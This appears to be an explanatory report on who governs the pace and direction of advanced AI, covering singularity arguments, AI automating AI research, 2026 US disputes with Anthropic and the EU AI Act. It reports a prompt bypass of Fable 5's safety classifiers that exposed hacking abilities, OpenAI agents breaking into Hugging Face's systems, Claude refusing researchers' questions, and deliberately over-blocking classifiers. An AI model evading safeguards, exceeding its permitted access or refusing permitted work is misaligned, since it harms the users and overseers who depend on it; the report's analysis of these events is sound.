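# Who Decides the Pace and Direction of the Singularity: Governments, Companies or Citizens

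## What is being decided, and what it means to share the benefits

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, by improving AI, make technical progress too fast for people to predict or control. A less extreme prospect is transformative AI, which would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments, companies and citizens each have some claim to decide how fast such systems arrive and what people may use them for. How safe the systems are and how widely their benefits spread depend partly on who decides.

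### The singularity and its doubters

The core argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought human survival depended on building it early.

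The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses it for the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential, so fast progress alone did not qualify. Most writers now call such intellect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. I. J. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

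Many experts doubt that any of this will happen, among them the psychologist Steven Pinker and Gordon Moore, whose "law" about computer chips underlies many of the forecasts. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to lead, on average, to at least one more. If the difficulty of finding further gains grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, the process dies away. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, observe that technologies tend to improve quickly for a while and then level off. Researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences were asked in a 2017 email survey whether the intelligence explosion argument was broadly correct. Half said this was unlikely or quite unlikely, 29% said it was likely or quite likely, and the rest put the chances at about even.

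That survey predates today's models, and some of the people building them now talk differently. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". He also described a smooth exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much milder than the break Vinge had in mind.

### How much AI research AI now does

Who decides is a pressing question because the laboratories report that AI already does much of the work of building AI. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. By August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Research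 acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, do 3.1 agent-workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. None of this amounts to a self-sustaining acceleration. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

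*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded each on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it completes most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. No outsider has yet confirmed these grades, which Claude models gave to Claude's own share of the work. Anthropic plans to admit independent evaluators who would, among other things, monitor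 its key metrics.

The more dramatic figures need even more caution. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a recurring test, Claude has to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up of real training.

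Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic itself invokes, probably explains part of why such gains on single tasks add up to less than a doubling of research speed. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If nine-tenths of the work goes ten times faster, for example, the whole goes a little over five times faster. The total gain can never reach ten times while people do the last tenth at their old speed, however fast AI does the rest. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

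The work that remains slow includes choosing goals, where Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and skilled people. OpenAI likewise reports that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. People still make these decisions, though perhaps not for long. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the odds that an AI model fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

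### Pace, direction and the four parts of sharing

Pace is how fast developers build and release more capable AI. OpenAI slowed its own pace in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

Direction concerns which abilities developers pursue and which uses they or the law allow. An early example came up in the questions after a 2018 talk by Jade Leung, an AI governance researcher. After Google engineers signed an open letter against selling AI to the government, Google said it would not sell it, while Microsoft said it would. The dispute was about customers and uses, not how soon either company would finish its next system.

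A measure aimed at either the pace or the direction of AI development can end up changing the other. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model, because early evidence pointed to dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, so total use barely changed.

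"Sharing the benefits" can mean at least four things: access to the technology, affordable prices, income or ownership, and a say in decisions. A free chatbot provides the first two, though the company can withdraw the free version. Its user owns no part of the company, receives none of its revenue and has no vote on what the next model will be able to do.

Even access to AI is uneven. Anthropic's usage index compares each country's use of Claude with the level its working-age population would predict. Singapore's use is 4.6 times the expected level, Canada's 2.9, Indonesia's 0.36, India's 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. Singapore therefore uses Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria per working-age person. The index correlates closely with national income. However, it covers only one company's product, and on its own it cannot show whether low use is due to price, poor connections or people having little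 use for the product.

People can have access to AI without receiving any of the income it generates. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly do the work of one of 1,000. If so, the company's owners have the first claim on the savings, and the 900 people who might have worked there could have excellent chatbots without receiving any of the money. Access and income are also separate from having a say in decisions. A public fund that held shares in AI companies could pay citizens a dividend while leaving every decision to management. Residents who vote down a data centre have a say, but they don't gain access or income by doing so.

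Promises about AI often shift from one of these parts to another. OpenAI writes that automated research can lower the cost of advanced intelligence "so that people worldwide can benefit", which is a promise about price. In the same document, it writes that artificial general intelligence, its term for the highly capable systems it wants to build, "must be democratically governed". That is a promise to give people a say, which lower prices would do nothing to fulfil.

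### Three candidates to decide

The case for governments is that only they can bind everyone, including unwilling developers, and that they have a mandate to provide public goods no private party would pay for. Leung granted both points in 2018 but argued that states were badly placed to lead in the early years, because their laws assume that technology stays the same and their authority stops at the border, while the problem is global. Leung also argued that governments lack the expertise to judge an uncertain technology, so they either restrict it too early out of fear or act too little and too late. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), still found governance frameworks struggling to keep pace with AI.

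One reader of Leung's transcript thought she had attacked a caricature. A legislature can set broad principles and leave the detail to specialists, require companies to prove they have taken suitable precautions, or make named executives legally responsible. Such rules go out of date more slowly than a list of banned products, so they help answer the objection that governments are too slow. They are a weaker answer to the objections that a government may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it regulates, or may pursue interests of its own. A government may also decline to act. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026).

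Companies know more about AI models than outsiders do. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and the developers of several of the largest no longer disclose their training code, dataset sizes or training time. An outsider who wanted to govern these models would first have to ask their makers for information. Leung built her argument on this advantage. Private laboratories see where the technology is heading before anyone else, and they already operate across borders.

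Her more contested claim was that companies can have an incentive to govern well. She assumed only that they protect their profits, not that they are kind. Badly made regulation costs them money, so they gain by acting before the state does. Public anger drives away customers and staff. A company that thinks far enough ahead will also see that it needs functioning markets and a stable society to sell anything. One of her precedents was the American DNA synthesis firms that voluntarily began screening customers' orders for malicious uses, a practice that became government policy a couple of years later.

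The first objection is that companies answer to investors. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic argued in June 2026 for the option of an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. People who buy shares for their growth have little reason to welcome a pause. Screening an order for DNA is also a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a flagship product, so that precedent is limited evidence that AI companies would accept one. The incentives Leung describes also lead firms to help write the rules early in order to avoid costly ones, which is much of what critics mean by capture. Her claim that laboratories escape the problem of pace looks weaker now that OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety work will keep up with its own models.

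Leung did not claim that companies were sufficient. They cannot pass laws, and she wanted outside bodies to check their compliance. When a questioner objected that laboratories are not democratic, she replied that one might trade some democracy for speed and better-designed rules. She said she had not solved the problem of what recourse the public would have if a laboratory went the wrong way. Another reader of the transcript defended corporate authority by arguing that customers freely choose a company's products and so endorse its expertise. That argument works for a shipping firm that advises on port standards but less well for AI, because people who never bought the product may lose a job to it or suffer from an accident.

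Citizens, the third candidate, bear the consequences, which is an old reason for giving someone a vote. Techno-progressivism, a school of thought that formed around the turn of the century, applies this reasoning to technology. Its adherents, such as the bioethicist James Hughes, welcome radical technical change and believe it can free people, but only if legitimate and accountable democratic authorities ensure that costs, risks and benefits are shared fairly. Most of them do not count new capabilities as progress without that fair distribution.

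Citizens have few direct ways to get any of this. They do not vote on training runs, but they can elect governments, change suppliers, protest or, if they work at a laboratory, refuse to build something. Most of these actions only influence someone else, who then decides, and the techno-progressive demand for accountable authorities also depends on the state. Leung's case for companies depends on citizens too, since public pressure is supposed to make good conduct profitable. She conceded that this pressure often fails, because some companies do not care about their reputation and "can get away with it".

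### Vinge's claim that nobody can stop it

All three cases assume that someone can decide, which Vinge denied. He argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". In his view, advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that passing laws against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

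He extended the argument from pace to direction. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. But he thought people could still set the initial conditions, much as a small push can determine how an avalanche starts. "We are the initiators," he wrote. He admitted that nobody may know which push is right.

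The argument assumes that no agreement to hold back can include everyone who matters, a premise Vinge did not defend at length. Anthropic was less certain of this in 2026. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, but that states have built ways to verify arms treaties before and might do so again. Vinge's claim is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. He said that the singularity could not be prevented, so a delay would not refute him. Evidence that a restriction held and rivals did not take over the work would weaken his claim, while evidence that the work moved elsewhere would strengthen it.

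Eight cases, most of them events and proposals of 2025 and 2026, provide evidence on this and on the three candidates. Each raises the same four questions:

- Who decided, and by what right? Owning a model, winning an election and gathering signatures confer different kinds of authority.
- What changed in pace or direction, compared with what would probably have happened anyway?
- What happened to safety, in practice as well as on paper?
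- Who gained or lost access, money or a say?

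## The US government's interventions against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US executive branch twice used its powers against a single AI developer, Anthropic. The first dispute was about direction. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to permit two uses. The second was about pace and access. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. In both disputes, officials relied largely on laws Congress passed in 2018, before today's AI models existed.

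### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays Al Jazeera's reporting, says the American military had used Claude in classified systems before its dispute with Anthropic began, and reportedly in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

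Pete Hegseth runs the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. In January he directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later court opinion. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until February 27 to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

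The Pentagon, like any customer, can buy from someone else if it dislikes a supplier's terms. Designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk also lets it forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for the department, though they may still use it for other customers. The government normally reserves this designation for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

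The Pentagon's main argument was that it could not rely on Claude in combat. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited an agency where Claude had refused researchers' questions and a possible operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during active operations. Hegseth also saw a risk that Anthropic would manipulate its models to undermine classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had since resolved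 Claude's refusals.

Anthropic's prohibitions also raise a question of authority. Voters elect the president, and Congress decides what the armed forces may lawfully do, so a supplier that adds its own prohibitions helps make a decision that nobody elected it to make. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that the military "needs full access" to any Anthropic model built into its sensitive systems, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. This argument is weak where no statute forbids a kind of surveillance or an autonomous weapon. An "any lawful use" clause then permits it, and only the restraint of the officials in charge can prevent it. Anthropic's prohibitions filled that gap in the law, though only for its own product.

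### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had issued the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. It argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety, had denied it due process, and had used a law meant for hostile suppliers against a company that merely disagreed. On March 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation under one statute while the case went on. In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court let the designation under the other statute stand for the time being. Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies.

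The final rulings split in the same way. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She later permanently barred the government from enforcing it. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently. The statute before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the D.C. Circuit applied, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm, only that the company trains Claude and that its training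 could constrain military operations. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, on the same facts. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals judges found that the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. They accepted that the Pentagon had not given Anthropic the notice and chance to reply that the law requires, but called this a harmless error.

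On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on November 18. Two days later Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stays in force unless the court rehears the case and Anthropic wins.

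Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are broader restrictions than the two Anthropic names. He also said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". But American forces had used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. That use is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was too dangerous to keep, although the 180-day limit allowed time to replace it.

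Anthropic puts its losses at billions of dollars in missed business, a figure no court has confirmed. Despite the exclusion, the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19. The exclusion may affect the direction of AI for longer than it affects Anthropic's finances. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that the government can now use the 2018 law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company can still withhold its own product from a use it considers wrong, but it risks a similar exclusion. Neither ruling limits autonomous weapons or surveillance, so the Pentagon can still look for a supplier that accepts its terms.

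### The executive order of June 2

The Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI on its first day and resisted most measures that might slow AI until the spring of 2026. According to Mondaq, it changed course after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. In April, Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to an early version, Mythos Preview.

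In late May, the White House abruptly postponed Trump's signing of an AI executive order after it had already invited AI executives to the event, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before wider release, while some industry officials wanted 14. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

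A developer first volunteers a new model for testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then runs classified benchmarks of how well the model can hack. A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then gets its period of access and works with the developer to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so they can repair their systems before attackers have it. Because the benchmarks are secret, attackers cannot learn what the NSA tests for, but outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat all developers alike.

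BGR's analysts think the 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, in which case the public would wait longer. But Ferraro, Growley and Raghavan (2026), in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, think it comes before public release.

Developers can choose whether to take part under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its purpose section, Trump credited America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order rules out mandatory licences or permits for developing or distributing AI models, a point the law firm K&L Gates stressed. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two AI models.

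### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, went to the general public, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the most important safeguard as a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, as a "safety margin", so that someone who tricks them slightly should still reach only harmless material.

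At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter.

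Americans also lost access to the models, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking their location would not have been enough, since the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. The order took effect at once, so the company could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for all customers. It did so the same day and left its older models running.

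Negotiations began immediately. On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the next day. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked for the evidence and the criteria, and asked whether other public models had the same ability. They also asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access.

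On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. According to The State of AI, he kept the power to change the list of partners or bring back the licence requirement at any time. His letter did not mention Fable 5, so that version remained unavailable even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted the safeguards.

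Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says stops over 99% of attempts to use the bypass that prompted the order. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse and would not answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

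### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government's formal reason, given in Lutnick's letter of June 12, was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic understood that the government also had a more specific worry. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities, and their report had reached the government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* attributes the order to warnings from "Amazon and other companies". Amazon had interests on both sides, since its cloud service sells access to Fable 5 and it is also a Glasswing partner.

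The two reasons are connected. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic ranks above those of all but the most skilled human experts. If someone could switch the safeguards off, a foreign intelligence officer would need only an ordinary account to use them. Officials could worry about this without being sure it had happened.

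Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, said that the technique had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company said it had seen no "universal" jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and did not believe that any developer could make a model that resists every bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models for a flaw of this size, it would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

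Anthropic disclosed in its June 30 account that the model had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company then tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 and its own small model Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. The evidence for them is decent but incomplete. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. It reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The 80 signatories took Anthropic's side, though many work for firms that want access to such models. Lutnick's letters and posts, as the press quoted them, mention a danger but contain no test results. In the last of them, he said only that the department had evaluated "the diversion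 risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Outsiders can therefore examine Anthropic's case in some detail but can hardly examine the government's.

### The preview before GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, "at the government's request". It had already shown the models to the government and shared the partners' names with officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the announcement. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and the best path to a broad release within weeks. The broad release followed in July.

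*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this preview "government-mandated", while OpenAI described a request. The difference may have mattered little in practice, because a competitor had lost its best models overnight two weeks earlier and a refusal would have carried an obvious risk. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he also said that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A cabinet member thus approved a commercial product while an order forbade mandatory permits.

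### Who lost access

The suspension was meant to keep a hacking tool from hostile states, but for two weeks it cut off everyone, including Americans, from both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that when Mythos 5 came back, the first approved users were all big US companies and agencies. Cyber defenders in partner countries had to wait, which left them without a tool they could use for defense. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies whose cyber capabilities "were stunted by the loss".

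Anthropic's customers had very little say in the directive. Americans could write to their members of Congress, and four members did ask questions. Foreign customers, such as a hospital in Lyon or a bank in Nairobi, could not vote in US elections, and no US official was responsible for considering their interests. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, brought one of the few legal challenges, asking a court to cancel the directive. The directive's withdrawal on June 30 gave the company what it wanted in practice but left open whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue it.

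*Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that this dependence gives other countries a reason to build their own models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. That would fit Vinge's claim that restrictions only move the work elsewhere. But the June order is weak evidence for that claim, because it lasted less than three weeks and changed who could use two finished products and when, without stopping anyone from training a model.

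### Protection or arbitrary power

There is a reasonable case for the government's intervention. Officials acted three days after the release, which doesn't fit Leung's view that the state acts too late. Amazon could only warn, and Anthropic did not think the flaw justified a recall, so only the state would have stopped the model. Officials also had to decide before they knew how serious the bypass was. If it had unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, waiting for proof could have been disastrous, whereas an unnecessary stop can be reversed in days. The intervention also brought the public lasting benefits, because Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for joint research.

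This defence justifies a short emergency stop better than it justifies the order Lutnick wrote. Nationality is a poor measure of danger. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but cut off a British hospital's security team. Reuters quoted a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested the model before launch and approved its release. A different part of the government then reversed that judgement and, by Anthropic's account, conveyed its evidence only orally. Other models that reportedly had the same capabilities stayed on the market.

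The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' capabilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but they call a worldwide requirement that covers every foreigner unprecedented. The Commerce Department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters did not think the department already had it.

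No public evidence shows that Lutnick acted out of hostility to Anthropic. He lifted the controls quickly, and OpenAI faced a similar though milder demand. But the administration was fighting Anthropic in two courts at the time, and a judge in one of them later found retaliation. Without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether hostility had motivated the controls.

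Officials cited a statute for each intervention. The Pentagon skipped the notice that the 2018 procurement law required before an exclusion, and the appeals court let the exclusion stand. The 2018 export law also provides for public notice and consultation between agencies, and the members of Congress asked whether the department had followed those steps. Both laws leave the decisive judgement to an official, and neither contains a test for when an AI model is too dangerous to release or too restricted to buy. The US lacked a law written for these decisions, with a standard that applied to every developer and a right to see the evidence and appeal.

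Anthropic asked for much the same on the night of the shutdown. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an interest here, since a large developer can meet demanding rules more easily than a small one. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that such control could lead to only a few companies' models being approved. DeepLearning.AI also has a relevant connection because its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

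The voluntary route has not yet supplied the missing standard. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework that Trump's June order had called for, but it declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Mayer Brown's lawyers had proposed a modest alternative within existing law. The Commerce Department could publish the technical thresholds that worry it, so that each developer would know before a release whether its model was likely to cross them.

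## Laws on frontier AI in Europe and the American states

The US government had no statute written for the purpose when it forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. The European Union has such a law in its AI Act of 2024, which lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw a model and sets out in advance what developers must do. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and Congress is arguing over whether such state laws should remain in force. Most of these laws make developers disclose and check their work, but few give anyone the power to decide how fast that work goes.

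### What the AI Act requires

The elected European Parliament and the governments of the member states jointly adopted the AI Act, which gives it a firmer democratic basis than a minister's letter. Its rules for frontier AI apply to providers of "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. These rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and bind any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

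According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of these models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. They must also have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free, open-source models with public parameters are exempt from the first two duties.

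Stricter rules begin at 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. The Act presumes that a model at this level rivals the most advanced ones and could therefore pose a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is unusually capable. Open-source models lose their exemption at this level.

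*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four further duties. The provider must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack.

Most large developers demonstrate compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, which turns these broad duties into specific measures. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. Meta must instead persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The legislature has set the principles and left the detail to specialists, much as one of Leung's critics recommended.

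Under the EU AI Act, a developer does not need a permit at any stage. It notifies the Commission, documents its tests and releases the model when it chooses. Unless the Commission intervenes, the Act affects the pace of development only through the work it requires of developers.

### What the Commission can now do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Finally, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model, or recall it.

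Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access to its model. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

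The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows a model to be withdrawn "where necessary and appropriate". The test is much stricter for an order to reduce a systemic risk, which requires an evaluation to have first raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Europe has better procedures than the US had in June, but it still relies on officials to judge when a model is too dangerous to sell, and it has no published technical threshold for that decision either.

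A negotiated outcome is more likely than a recall. If a developer offers to reduce a risk, the European Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. The Commission calls its technical dialogues with developers the "first tool of choice" and planned to intensify them after August 2.

### What it has done so far

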